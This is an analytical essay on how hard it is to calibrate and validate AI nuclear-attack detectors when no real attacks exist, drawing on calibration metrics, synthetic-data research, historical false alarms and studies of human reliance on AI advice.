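The usual picture of calibration is a reliability diagram. Engineers sort a detector's predictions into bins by stated confidence, then plot the average confidence in each bin against the share of predictions that were right. A perfectly calibrated detector gives points on the diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average vertical distance from that diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

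$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B_m* is the set of predictions in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of the bin's predictions that were right, and conf is their average stated confidence. The following figures are invented and describe a launch detector that has scored 10,010 heat sources.

| Stated chance of a launch | Events | Share that were launches | Gap |
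|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 4% | 1 point |
| 50% | 200 | 45% | 5 points |
| 95% | 5,900 | 96% | 1 point |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0% | 99.9 points |

The detector's ECE is low, at 1.2%, even though it was wrong all ten times it gave a launch a probability near 100%. Without the last row the ECE would be 1.1%, so being wrong every time at the highest confidence level adds only 0.1 percentage points.

This weakness is general. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, prove that for any dataset with at least one wrong prediction, there is a set of confidences that keeps the ECE below 1/*N* while the risk from overconfidence is as large as one likes. They measure that risk with a "calibrated size ratio", which weights each error by how surprising it should have been:

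$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{errors}} \frac{1}{1-\text{conf}_i}$$

An error at 95% confidence has a weight of 20, and one at 99.9% has a weight of 1,000. A well-calibrated detector scores about 1, and overconfidence raises the score. In the table, the ten bad predictions raise the score from about 0.8 to 1.8, revealing overconfidence that is not visible in the ECE.

Even the better measure can fail for an attack detector that makes a decision every minute. Suppose the detector is 99% confident in every decision and its only errors in a year are three false alarms. Over all 525,600 decisions, the ratio of actual to expected errors is about 0.0006, because nearly all the decisions are correct ones made in quiet minutes. Over the three alarms alone, the ratio is 100. Any useful measure therefore has to cover the alarms separately.

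One could also report the largest gap in any bin, called the maximum calibration error. It would flag the last row of the table. But *Socrates Loss* (2026) omits this measure because sparsely filled bins and rare events can make it unstable. A single false alarm in a bin of its own would produce a gap of nearly 100 points, even if the error were due to chance.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out that errors can also cancel within a bin. If a detector reports 90% confidence and is right 99% of the time over open ocean but 81% of the time over snow, a reliability diagram that mixes the two equally will show perfect calibration.

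The hardest problem in calibrating an attack detector is that a program always reporting "no attack, 100% certain" would have had an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero since the first warning satellite, because no attack has occurred. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a milder version, in which constant high confidence produces a deceptively low ECE when nearly all answers are right. To avoid favoring such constant predictions, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on other scores, including the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between stated probability and outcome. That works when the data includes both kinds of outcome, but if it contains no attacks, the useless program also gets a perfect Brier score.

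### Too few cases at high confidence

Detectors for other rare events show how little a few positive cases can establish about calibration. *EVEREST* (2026) tested a model that forecasts strong solar flares up to 72 hours ahead. The model assigned a probability above 80% to only eight test windows, and a flare followed every time. The expected calibration error for those eight was still 0.19, because the predicted probability was about 81% and the observed frequency was 100%. For the common case of no flare, the error was under 0.01.

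*EVEREST* attributes the larger error to the small sample and calls the model highly trustworthy at high confidence. The explanation for the error is sound, since a forecaster with a true success rate of 81% would get eight out of eight about 19% of the time. But eight cases are too few to show that the model is highly trustworthy. By the usual 95% standard, eight successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and the range is wider if several windows cover the same flare. An attack detector has no such cases to be tested on.

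Rarity can distort how a model ranks its answers as well as the percentages it assigns to them. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested language models on diagnosing rare diseases and found that the largest model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the rarest. On the rarest, the probability that the model assigned to its own words tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so a hospital that kept only the most probable answers would have tended to keep wrong ones. The same model did much better when it stated its confidence in words. The researchers could tell which signal to trust because they had confirmed diagnoses, and nobody has the equivalent for nuclear attacks.

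### Correcting for a different base rate

Developers often give a classifier far more examples of a rare class than it will meet in use, so that it has enough to learn from. Its probabilities then reflect the training mix. If the share of attacks was π in training and is π′ in use, Bayes' rule turns the classifier's output *p* into a corrected probability:

$$p' = \frac{\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p}{\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p + \dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}\,(1-p)}$$

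Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, give the version for any number of classes.

Suppose engineers train a detector on ten-minute stretches of sensor data, half of them simulated attacks and half ordinary readings, and one day it reports a 99.9% chance of attack. The training base rate is π = 0.5, and the base rate for ten minutes in an ordinary year is π′ = 1/53,000,000, so the corrected probability is about 1 in 53,000. If the chance of an attack sometime in a particular week is 1%, the same output during that week is corrected to about 1%.

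The detector would have to report 99.999998% confidence for the corrected probability to reach 50% in the ordinary year. To support that confidence level by testing, engineers would need about 160 million test cases reported at that level without an error.

The correction also requires a value for the base rate, π′. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's own output on new data, starting with the mix of classes among its most confident predictions. The method worked in their tests on standard collections of small images, where every class was present. If there has been no attack, an attack detector's most confident predictions of attack have all been false alarms, and the method would start by counting them as attacks. People would have to supply the base rate by judgment instead.

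A more serious limit is that the formula holds only if attacks and harmless activity each look the same in use as they did in training. Both can change. Whiting told the Senate that China is developing hypersonic glide vehicles and an orbital bombardment system that can approach from any direction to evade early-warning radars. If every training attack came over the Arctic, the detector might give a very low score to one from the south, and adjusting the base rate would not fix that.

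Changes in harmless activity can be just as misleading. Suppose a detector uses a single sign, the launch of many missiles at once. This happens in half of all attacks and, during the training period, in one in a million peaceful ten-minute periods, or about once in 19 years. The likelihood ratio is 500,000, so in the crisis week the corrected probability of attack is 83%. Then a regional war begins, and large salvos occur about once a week. The ratio falls to about 500 and the true probability to 0.5%, but the detector still uses the old ratio and reports 83%, even with the right base rate.

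### Calibration under cloud

Tests on satellite images show more directly what happens when readings change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models that classify or map such images, adding increasing amounts of simulated cloud and other degradation. Every model got worse as the degradation increased.

On two collections where all the models saw the same color images, those pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures had an average expected calibration error of 0.023 in clear conditions, and general-purpose models had 0.024. Under heavy simulated cloud, the errors rose to 0.44 and 0.25, respectively. The specialist models became more overconfident than the general ones, and no one could have predicted this from the clear images. Clouds were probably involved in the Soviet alarm of 1983 as well, so a warning satellite could realistically face this kind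 of change, though classifying land use is a very different task from spotting a rocket plume.

The standard repairs, such as temperature scaling and averaging several separately trained models, did not restore calibration. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant that engineers choose on separate data. A third method, based on a statistical model called a Gaussian process, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) likewise found that corrections applied after training could worsen a model's calibration when photographs differed greatly from the training data.

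The failures that Lehmann and colleagues found are not inevitable. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a training method that had a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of image corruption tested. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that its method reduced calibration error on data with shifted inputs. But researchers learned which methods worked by scoring them on shifted data with known answers. A developer choosing among these methods for an attack detector could compare them on unusual fires and launches, but would have to assume that the ranking also held for attacks.

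### What a simulated attack can teach

Because there are no real attacks to learn from, the training attacks have to be artificial, though parts of them can be realistic. Physicists can calculate very accurately how a missile moves once its motors burn out. The plumes can come from recordings, since the US National Air and Space Intelligence Center keeps a catalog of the infrared and electromagnetic signatures of missiles and aircraft, according to CSIS. Engineers could overlay hundreds of recorded launches to simulate a large raid and test whether the tracking software can handle it. They could also vary the number, timing and direction of the missiles far more widely than these have varied in real launches.

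The attacker's plan and everything else that would be happening at the time are less certain. An enemy might begin by jamming radars or blinding satellites, and nobody knows what the sensors would then record. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) notes that simulated data also tends to lack the noise and rare events of real data. If all the attacks in the training set are clean and all the peaceful readings are noisy, a model can score perfectly by learning to tell simulated data from real data instead of learning to recognize an attack.

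Such a model would be particularly dangerous if test data leaked onto live displays, as it did at NORAD in November 1979. If the model had been trained on the same kind of scenario, that data would have matched almost exactly the examples its developers had labeled as attacks.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that if some real inputs lie outside what the simulator can produce, and the model is flexible enough, even unlimited synthetic test data can't rule out failure on those inputs. To demonstrate this, they used 32,200 generated counterparts of real photographs and deliberately built a classifier that misclassified at most 0.5% of the generated images and up to 99.25% of the real ones.

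That is a worst case. Among a range of models trained in the ordinary way, those that did better on synthetic images also tended to do better on real ones. The paper also proves a limit on the error when neither the model's answers nor the true probabilities can change abruptly between similar inputs. The limit depends on how often real inputs fall outside the range covered by the synthetic ones, which is unknown for nuclear attacks.

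Simulation has worked well in robotics. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues, 2025), a wheeled robot trained in a simulator reached its goal 31 percentage points more often than the same system trained on real data. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), models trained on 4,000 synthetic images to find industrial parts improved after seeing just one real image, and five closed most of the remaining gap. With one of the synthetic datasets, the detection score rose from 95.1 to 98.8 out of 100 after ten real images.

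These successes support the use of simulators, but in both cases it took real trials to show how well the training had worked. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) argues more generally that a simulator's output alone can't establish whether its data will help, so somebody has to evaluate the result on real data. An attack detector can't have even one real example of an attack. The nuclear-conversation classifier had the easier task of recognizing text, and even it flagged harmless discussions of the news after doing well on synthetic prompts.

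### Three thousand years without an error

The false alarm rate is easier to test than the detection of attacks, because every quiet day is a real example. The difficulty is the amount of time required. With a yearly chance of attack of 1 in 1,000, most alarms are true only if false ones occur less than once in about 1,000 years. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence requires

$$\frac{3}{T} < \frac{1}{1{,}000} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T > 3{,}000$$

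system-years without a false alarm. A system-year is one system running for one year. A single false alarm during the test would raise the requirement to about 4,700.

| Running time without a false alarm | What it would show about the false alarm rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1.1 years | Below NORAD's rate in 1979 and early 1980 (2.7 serious alarms a year) |
| 3.5 years | Below NORAD's average for 1977 to 1983 (about 0.9 a year) |
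| 10 years | Below 0.3 a year |
| 3,000 years | Below 1 in 1,000 years |
| 27,000 years | Below 1 in 9,000 years, enough for nine in ten alarms to be true |

The Defense Support Program was the longest-serving series of American warning satellites. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the United States launched the first in 1970 and retired the last two in September 2026. Even if all 23 satellites had worked for the whole 56 years, they would have accumulated 1,288 satellite-years, less than half of what the test requires.

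Adding up satellites like this overstates the evidence, because a solar eruption or a software error can affect several at once. Running 3,000 copies of a detector on the same data for a year would be even less useful, since they would all make the same mistakes. Engineers could simulate 3,000 years of peaceful readings in much less time, but the result would depend on how well the simulator reproduced rare natural events. In 1960 the designers of the Thule radar had not allowed for echoes from the Moon, and they would presumably have left them out of a simulation too.

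The first two rows of the table are much more achievable. A few years of testing could show that a new detector raises fewer false alarms than NORAD's old computers did. That would be a real improvement, but the testing could not show that an alarm from the detector was probably true.

### Ways to learn more from limited data

The quickest remedy is to replay old sensor data through the new detector. The current US satellites send down both raw infrared data and the events they have already detected, according to a Department of Defense fact sheet (2023), so a new program can process the same scene from the raw data. The military has not said how much of this data it has kept. If there were 15 years of it, engineers could replay it in far less time, and a run with no false alarms would put the false alarm rate below 0.2 a year.

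Replay also lets engineers compare two detectors on identical data and check how each handles the strangest readings in the archive. But if they keep adjusting a detector until it passes, they will have fitted it to the archive's oddities. They need to set aside some years of data for a single final test. Replaying sensor data can't expose faults later in the warning system, such as NORAD's failing chip in June 1980.

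Parallel running covers more of the system. The new detector receives live data alongside the existing one, but its output goes only to evaluators and can't trigger a conference or an alert. This tests the real data links and current conditions, including new rockets and new wars. Evaluators can investigate each disagreement between the two systems. However, parallel running can't be sped up, and a calm year reveals little about how the detector would perform in a crisis. It also can't show how duty officers would respond to the new detector's alarms, because they never see them.

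A detector could also withhold a probability when its input is unlike anything in its training data. Low confidence does not reliably identify such inputs. Lehmann and colleagues let their models abstain whenever confidence was low, but under the heaviest cloud the models still answered almost every time, with an average accuracy of 15%. A separate program that looks for unfamiliar inputs may do better. Engineers could test one by leaving every volcanic eruption out of the training data, then checking whether the program flags eruptions.

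Such a test shows only that the program notices eruptions. A real attack would probably be the most unfamiliar input an attack detector ever received. If it abstains then, officers lose its help when they most need it, and if it doesn't, they have a number that nobody has been able to check. Abstaining is still the safer design if officers can see the separate satellite and radar readings and have practiced working from them. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, similarly wants warning systems to keep working without AI, and suggests using several algorithms trained on different data so that one bad dataset can't mislead them all.

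Finally, testers can try to deceive the detector. They might feed it decoys, forged radar tracks or an exercise scenario, or disguise a simulated attack as a space launch. Every successful deception reveals a specific flaw that engineers can work on, so these tests are valuable even without a real attack for comparison.

A run of failed attempts to fool the detector is much harder to interpret. Even 300 failures would put the success rate below 1% only for the kinds of trick the testers tried, and an enemy would be looking for a different kind.

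## Which human checks caught the errors

Nobody can fully test an attack detector in advance, so people will have to catch some of its mistakes during an alarm. In past alarms, they usually caught them by finding information that had not passed through the faulty part.

| Alarm | What exposed the error | Did the check bypass the faulty part? | Time taken | Already in motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
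| PARCS radar, June 1978 | Other sensors should have reported a real attack earlier; NORAD found a computer mistake | Yes | 7-minute conference | Threat assessment conference |
| Mount Hebo radar, October 1979 | No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted impact time was passing | Yes | Minutes | Threat assessment conference |
| Simulated attack, November 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Yes | 1 minute to first doubts, under 6 to a verdict | Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
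| Kuril launches, March 1980 | The missiles landed in Kamchatka | Nothing was faulty | 5-minute conference | The president's airborne command post began to taxi |
| Faulty message equipment, 3 June 1980 | Sensors showed no attack, and the numbers made no sense | Yes | 2 to 3 minutes to doubt the data, 32 to end the conference | Bomber crews started engines |
| Soviet satellite, September 1983 | Few missiles, a new system and no visible plume | Mostly no | Probably several minutes | The alarm had probably reached the General Staff |
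| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Its track led out to sea | Nothing was faulty | 8 to 10 minutes | Some orders to raise readiness, by one account |
| Hawaii alert, January 2018 | Staff knew it was a drill, and the military confirmed there was no launch | Yes | About 1 minute, 3 with confirmation | The warning had reached phones across the state |
| AI report on a Chinese ship, 2026 | Officials went back to the underlying intelligence | Yes | Not public | Aircraft were in the air |

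Petrov's evidence in 1983 was the least independent, because the pictures he checked came from the same satellites as the alarm. In most of the other cases, people had better evidence, but some precaution had begun before they finished weighing it.

### How much each check could settle

Checking the raw sensor readings was decisive in November 1979 and June 1980. If a working sensor detects 99% of attacks and has had time to detect one, a blank reading lowers the estimated odds of an attack about a hundredfold. The check works equally well against realistic and crude false attacks because it doesn't depend on how the attack looks. It fails when the error starts in the sensor or its software, as in 1983, unless a different kind of sensor is also in use.

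Comparing the displays at different command posts helps mainly when they disagree. On 3 June 1980 the displays showed different numbers, so something had to be wrong with the messages. In November 1979 all four displays matched, but only because they repeated one source. Telephoning NORAD was more useful on 3 June because its screens received data by another route.

Asking whether a reported attack makes strategic sense usually only raises doubt about the alarm. Petrov reasoned that five missiles were too few for an American attack, which made an attack less likely but didn't rule it out. This check would fail if a false alarm resembled a plausible attack, as the exercise scenario did in November 1979. It could also lead officers to dismiss a real attack that didn't follow the expected plan.

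The most reliable check is to wait for the track or the predicted impact. This resolved the Kuril alarm, and it would eventually have exposed every false attack in the table. But a country that waits for impact can no longer launch before the missiles land. Tracking takes less time, though in 1995 it could not quickly rule out a high-altitude burst meant to blind Russian radars.

Political context affects how likely an attack seems before the alarm, but it is not evidence of whether the alarm is genuine. It was a good reason to doubt alarms in quiet periods, but in a crisis the same reasoning would make a false alarm more believable. This makes it the check most likely to fail when leaders are already frightened.

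Hart and Goldwater also asked whether anyone could write checklists for every scenario, and whether controllers had enough training to balance a checklist against their own judgment. In Hawaii, the staff had a checklist for sending a warning but not for withdrawing a false one.

### Hawaii's 38 minutes

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile and telling them to seek shelter. No sensor had detected a missile. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) traced the alert to a drill at the state's warning office during a change of shift.

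The drill began with a recorded telephone message. The message opened and closed with the word "exercise", repeated three times, but it also included the live alert's statement that this was not a drill. One employee believed the threat was real. He chose the live alert from a menu that also offered a test version, then clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

His colleagues knew immediately that it was a mistake. By 8:07 a.m., the minute the alert reached phones, the office was telling a caller that it was false. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) reported that US Pacific Command confirmed at 8:10 that there had been no launch. At 8:13 the office canceled the alert, which kept it from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already received it.

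The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. Governor David Ige had known since 8:09 that the alert was false but did not repost the correction until 8:24 because, he said, he didn't know his Twitter password, according to MPR News (2018). The correction went out to phones and broadcasters at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning, which is longer than a land-based missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States.

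Oliveira found that the agency wrongly believed it had to consult FEMA, the federal emergency agency, before sending a correction. That mistake explains only part of the delay. In Oliveira's timeline, an official first tried to call FEMA at 8:26 and had its agreement by 8:30. Nineteen minutes had passed before the first call, and drafting and sending the correction took another 15.

The lack of preparation probably mattered more. The office had practiced its missile checklist 26 times, but the checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. Planners had already noticed that it needed an "all clear" message. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* reports that calls from the public about the false alert also overwhelmed the agency's small staff and contributed to the delay in correcting it.

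McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testified for the US communications regulator that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one employee thought the threat was real. Hawaii's emergency management agency introduced a two-person rule the same day. Such a rule works well when one person misunderstands, but it would have helped much less in November 1979, when every officer who relied on NORAD's display saw the same false attack.

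Missile crews can also keep responding to a false alarm after someone has found the error. On 3 June 1980 the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. A warning system therefore needs to send cancellations by the same routes as alarms and just as fast, and crews need to practice cancellations.

### What a record without a mistaken launch proves

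In the November 1979 memo that Odom forwarded, Brown assured Carter that the warning system corrects its errors before they spread dangerously. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, which supports Brown's claim to some extent.

About ten of the sixteen known alarms were serious enough to move forces or reach senior commanders. If each had the same independent chance of ending in a mistaken launch, the method behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 26% on that chance.

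A much lower risk would still be worrying. If each alarm had a 5% chance of leading to a launch, ten alarms would pass without a launch about 60% of the time. Showing that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 serious alarms without a launch, or more than a century even at the 2.7 a year NORAD had in its worst period.

The alarms differed from one another and were not independent. The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from the same fault, which officers recognized more easily the second time. The danger may also have been concentrated in a few alarms. If nine had carried no risk and the tenth a 50% risk, there would still have been a 50% chance of a clean record.

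Only two of the known alarms, in November 1961 and October 1962, clearly fell within an acute crisis between the superpowers. Human checks caught both errors, but two successes only put an upper bound of 78% on the checks' failure rate, so the record provides almost no statistical assurance that they would work in a crisis. The record also suffers from selection bias, because if one of these alarms had led to a large nuclear war, nobody might have survived to compile the list.

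Barriers such as the Soviet preliminary command and the further orders that American bomber crews needed also helped prevent a launch, so the absence of one doesn't measure how well people judge alarms. A government would be wrong to treat its officers' lack of fatal mistakes as a reason to remove those barriers.

### Following a machine's advice

Experiments can measure how often people accept wrong advice, although none reproduces a nuclear alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

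In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues attribute the gap to military education and familiarity with AI, but they did not test that explanation. The civilians also took part three years before the cadets, in 2022. In practice rounds the civilians were right only 52% of the time, against 77% for the cadets, and people who are close to guessing have good reason to take advice.

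The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which is probably far too high an estimate. The number of trials counted roughly matches the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to count people who already agreed with the AI, and had no reason to switch, as having rejected its advice.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description contained no information about accuracy, yet they treat the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Officers could likewise put too much trust in a detector that its developers had tested on thousands of launches but never on an attack.

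*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

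More encouragingly, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was absent or much weaker in studies where experts performed tasks from their own work. Many of the studies with strong effects used online workers with no stake in the answer. The radiologists are a clear exception, so expertise reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

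The difficulty of checking the advice may explain part of the difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more often when its answer is harder to verify. Checking a mammogram rating takes fine judgment, whereas an officer can quickly check a claim of 200 missiles against a separate satellite display that shows no launches. Without that display, the officer's position would be more like the radiologists'.

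### Repeated false alarms and missed targets

Brown worried in June 1980 that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. No real attack followed, so his worry was never tested. On 6 June, after two false alarms in the previous nine days, bomber crews still ran to their aircraft, but the alert ended in about half the time it took on 3 June. Officers had learned to recognize the fault, and they may also have begun to take such alarms less seriously. Either change would have made them quicker to dismiss the next alarm.

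*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence. In the study, 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue, a tropical disease that is very rare in Europe. Each person completed 60 trials with an AI that diagnosed dengue far too often and 60 with a balanced one. Half the advice shown from each AI was correct, so only the pattern of errors differed.

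When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 55% of the time with the balanced AI but only 12% with the one that kept warning of dengue. This supports Brown's worry, because people mostly ignored good advice from a system that raised too many false alarms. Yet their first guesses drifted toward dengue over the trials. Repeated warnings seem to have made the rare disease feel more likely even as participants stopped trusting the source. Officers might likewise distrust a detector and still come to expect an attack.

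This was a small study of laypeople with little at stake, and advice that is wrong half the time deserves some distrust. A real-world parallel comes from cancer screening, where women who have had a false alarm are more likely to delay or skip later screening, according to research cited in *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024).

People also miss rare targets even when no false alarms have discouraged them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. Nuclear attack is far rarer than the targets in these experiments, but a missile alarm is also harder to overlook than a faint shadow on a scan. The effect is therefore more relevant to someone watching raw readings for hours than to an officer responding to a siren.

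Patterson and Kunar tested whether AI messages help people find cancer in mammograms. In four experiments, 152 non-experts each examined 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The AI flagged 20 of these cancers and 90 healthy images, so 18% of its warnings were true, close to the 16% calculated for a missile detector in a week of crisis. People relied on the AI too much in all the versions, but they missed fewer cancers when it gave only definite warnings than when it labeled every image. A constant "no attack" message might similarly discourage officers from looking for themselves.

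Training can shift these habits. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026), a field experiment on a medical labeling platform, found that workers missed fewer abnormal cells when their feedback contained a balanced mix of normal and abnormal examples. Asking them for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. But some remedies reduce misses but increase false alarms, as falsely telling people that they had overlooked cancers did in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

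Simulated attacks are the obvious way to give missile crews balanced practice. Crews need these simulations often, but they should run on equipment that can't send a live warning, because drills and tests caused the Hawaii alert, the American alarm of November 1979 and a Soviet alarm in January 1978.

### Raw data, explanations and saved time

The most important design choice for a learned detector is whether officers keep a view of the sensors that doesn't pass through the detector. Officers caught NORAD's computer errors because they had a separate view of the sensors. Nobody can read the full output of a modern infrared satellite by eye, so in practice a simple, separate program would have to show officers the heat sources and radar tracks without judging whether they are an attack.

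Officers would need this view more than before, because the pattern check would be much less useful. A learned detector raises an alarm when readings resemble the attacks in its training data, so its false alarms would tend to look like plausible attacks, unlike the random 2s of June 1980.

Officers would also need practice using it. Most of the ten or so missile display conferences that NORAD held each day in 1983 were routine. If an AI system handled all the routine events, officers would lose most of their experience of dismissing harmless readings.

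The selection of cases left to people could also mislead them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied systems that pass doubtful cases to a human in *Too Much of the Same*. About 3% of the X-rays in one training set showed pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. When the systems could pass on only 10% of all cases, they passed on 38% to 48% of those with pneumothorax, so the condition was overrepresented among the cases people received.

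The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each. Those who received mostly one type became less accurate on that type, whichever it was. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. Similarly, an officer who sees only suspicious readings, nearly all of them harmless, might start to believe that some must be real instead of learning to ignore them. The effect may be weaker in missile warning because officers know that attacks are extremely rare, while the participants didn't know what mix to expect.

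Explanations can help or do harm, depending on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked without AI. There was no clear gain when the AI gave only a diagnosis or a ranked list of five possibilities.

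When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list followed its top answer 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 25% to 31% for those who saw only a diagnosis and 30% for those who saw the reasoning. A missile display that ranked "attack, test launch, debris, glare, fault" might also pull officers toward the first item, even if its designers thought listing the alternatives was careful.

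The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than the main result suggests, because the AI was right more often in that format (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). One analysis that adjusted for this still favored step-by-step reasoning. Another, limited to cases in which the AI did equally well in every format, found no significant benefit. Radiologists were also about as likely to follow the advice when the explanation was wrong as when it was correct. In missile warning, an explanation would be most useful if it pointed to readings that officers could check on a separate display.

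A faster detector could also give people more time to check, but recent military experience suggests that commanders use the speed to attack targets faster instead. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, an AI system for identifying targets, to work about 100 times faster. Twenty people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly took minutes to give commanders information that used to take hours or days, which helped US forces attack thousands of targets quickly.

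Those choices make sense in a conventional campaign, where speed is an advantage. In nuclear warning, shorter deadlines would remove the time in which people caught past errors. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could speed up escalation while overwhelming leaders with information. A government that wanted officers to spend the saved minutes checking would have to write that into its procedures, for example by requiring them to look at the separate sensor display before calling a higher conference.

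### AI as a second checker

AI might do more good by checking alarms than by raising them. Several past errors involved a comparison that somebody failed to make or could not make quickly, and software could make it within seconds:

- In November 1979, it could have compared NORAD's display with the satellite and radar readings.
- At Mount Hebo, it could have looked for old rocket bodies about to fall from orbit near the radar contact.
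- In 1995, it could have matched the Norwegian rocket's track with the launch notice, provided somebody had entered the notice.
- In Hawaii, it could have noticed that a live alert was about to go out during a scheduled drill.

Ordinary programs could do some of this checking, and NORAD added checks on its outgoing messages in 1980. A learned model would be more useful for messy material, such as a launch notice written for ships or a report whose central claim came from a chatbot.

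Medical research supports having the person decide first. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, by Patterson and Kunar, cites work suggesting that people rely too much on AI marks, especially when the marks appear before they have made an initial decision. It also cites a breast screening study in which an AI acted as an independent second reader and did about as well as a second human reader, sometimes better.

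The benefit may be smaller for experts. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains, and further reasoning by the AI didn't restore them.

A checker could also make officers less careful. Suppose officers wrongly believe 5% of serious false alarms, and an independent checker catches 80% of those mistakes. The share that gets through falls to 1%. If officers relax because they expect the checker to catch errors, and start to believe 25% of serious false alarms, the share rises back to 5%. The checker would also help less if it had learned from the same simulated attacks as the detector.

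If the checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct attack warnings and officers always followed it, a warning system with 99% sensitivity would detect only about 94% of attacks. A safer design would have the checker identify a specific conflict, such as a display showing 200 missiles while working satellites show none, and leave the officer to confirm it.

It could also suggest where to look next. CTC Sentinel (2025) describes a test in which drones mapped nuclear contamination faster when operators sent them where uncertainty was greatest instead of where the threat was greatest. During an alarm, the equivalent would be to ask for the reading that best separates an attack from a fault, such as a second satellite's view of the same spot. A land-based missile would usually leave time for this, but a submarine-launched one might not.

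Hart and Goldwater recommended in 1980 that the people who judge whether the country is under attack remain separate from those who would respond. Designers could apply the same rule to software by separating the program that checks warnings from any program that prepares strike options, so that an error in one can't spread to the other.
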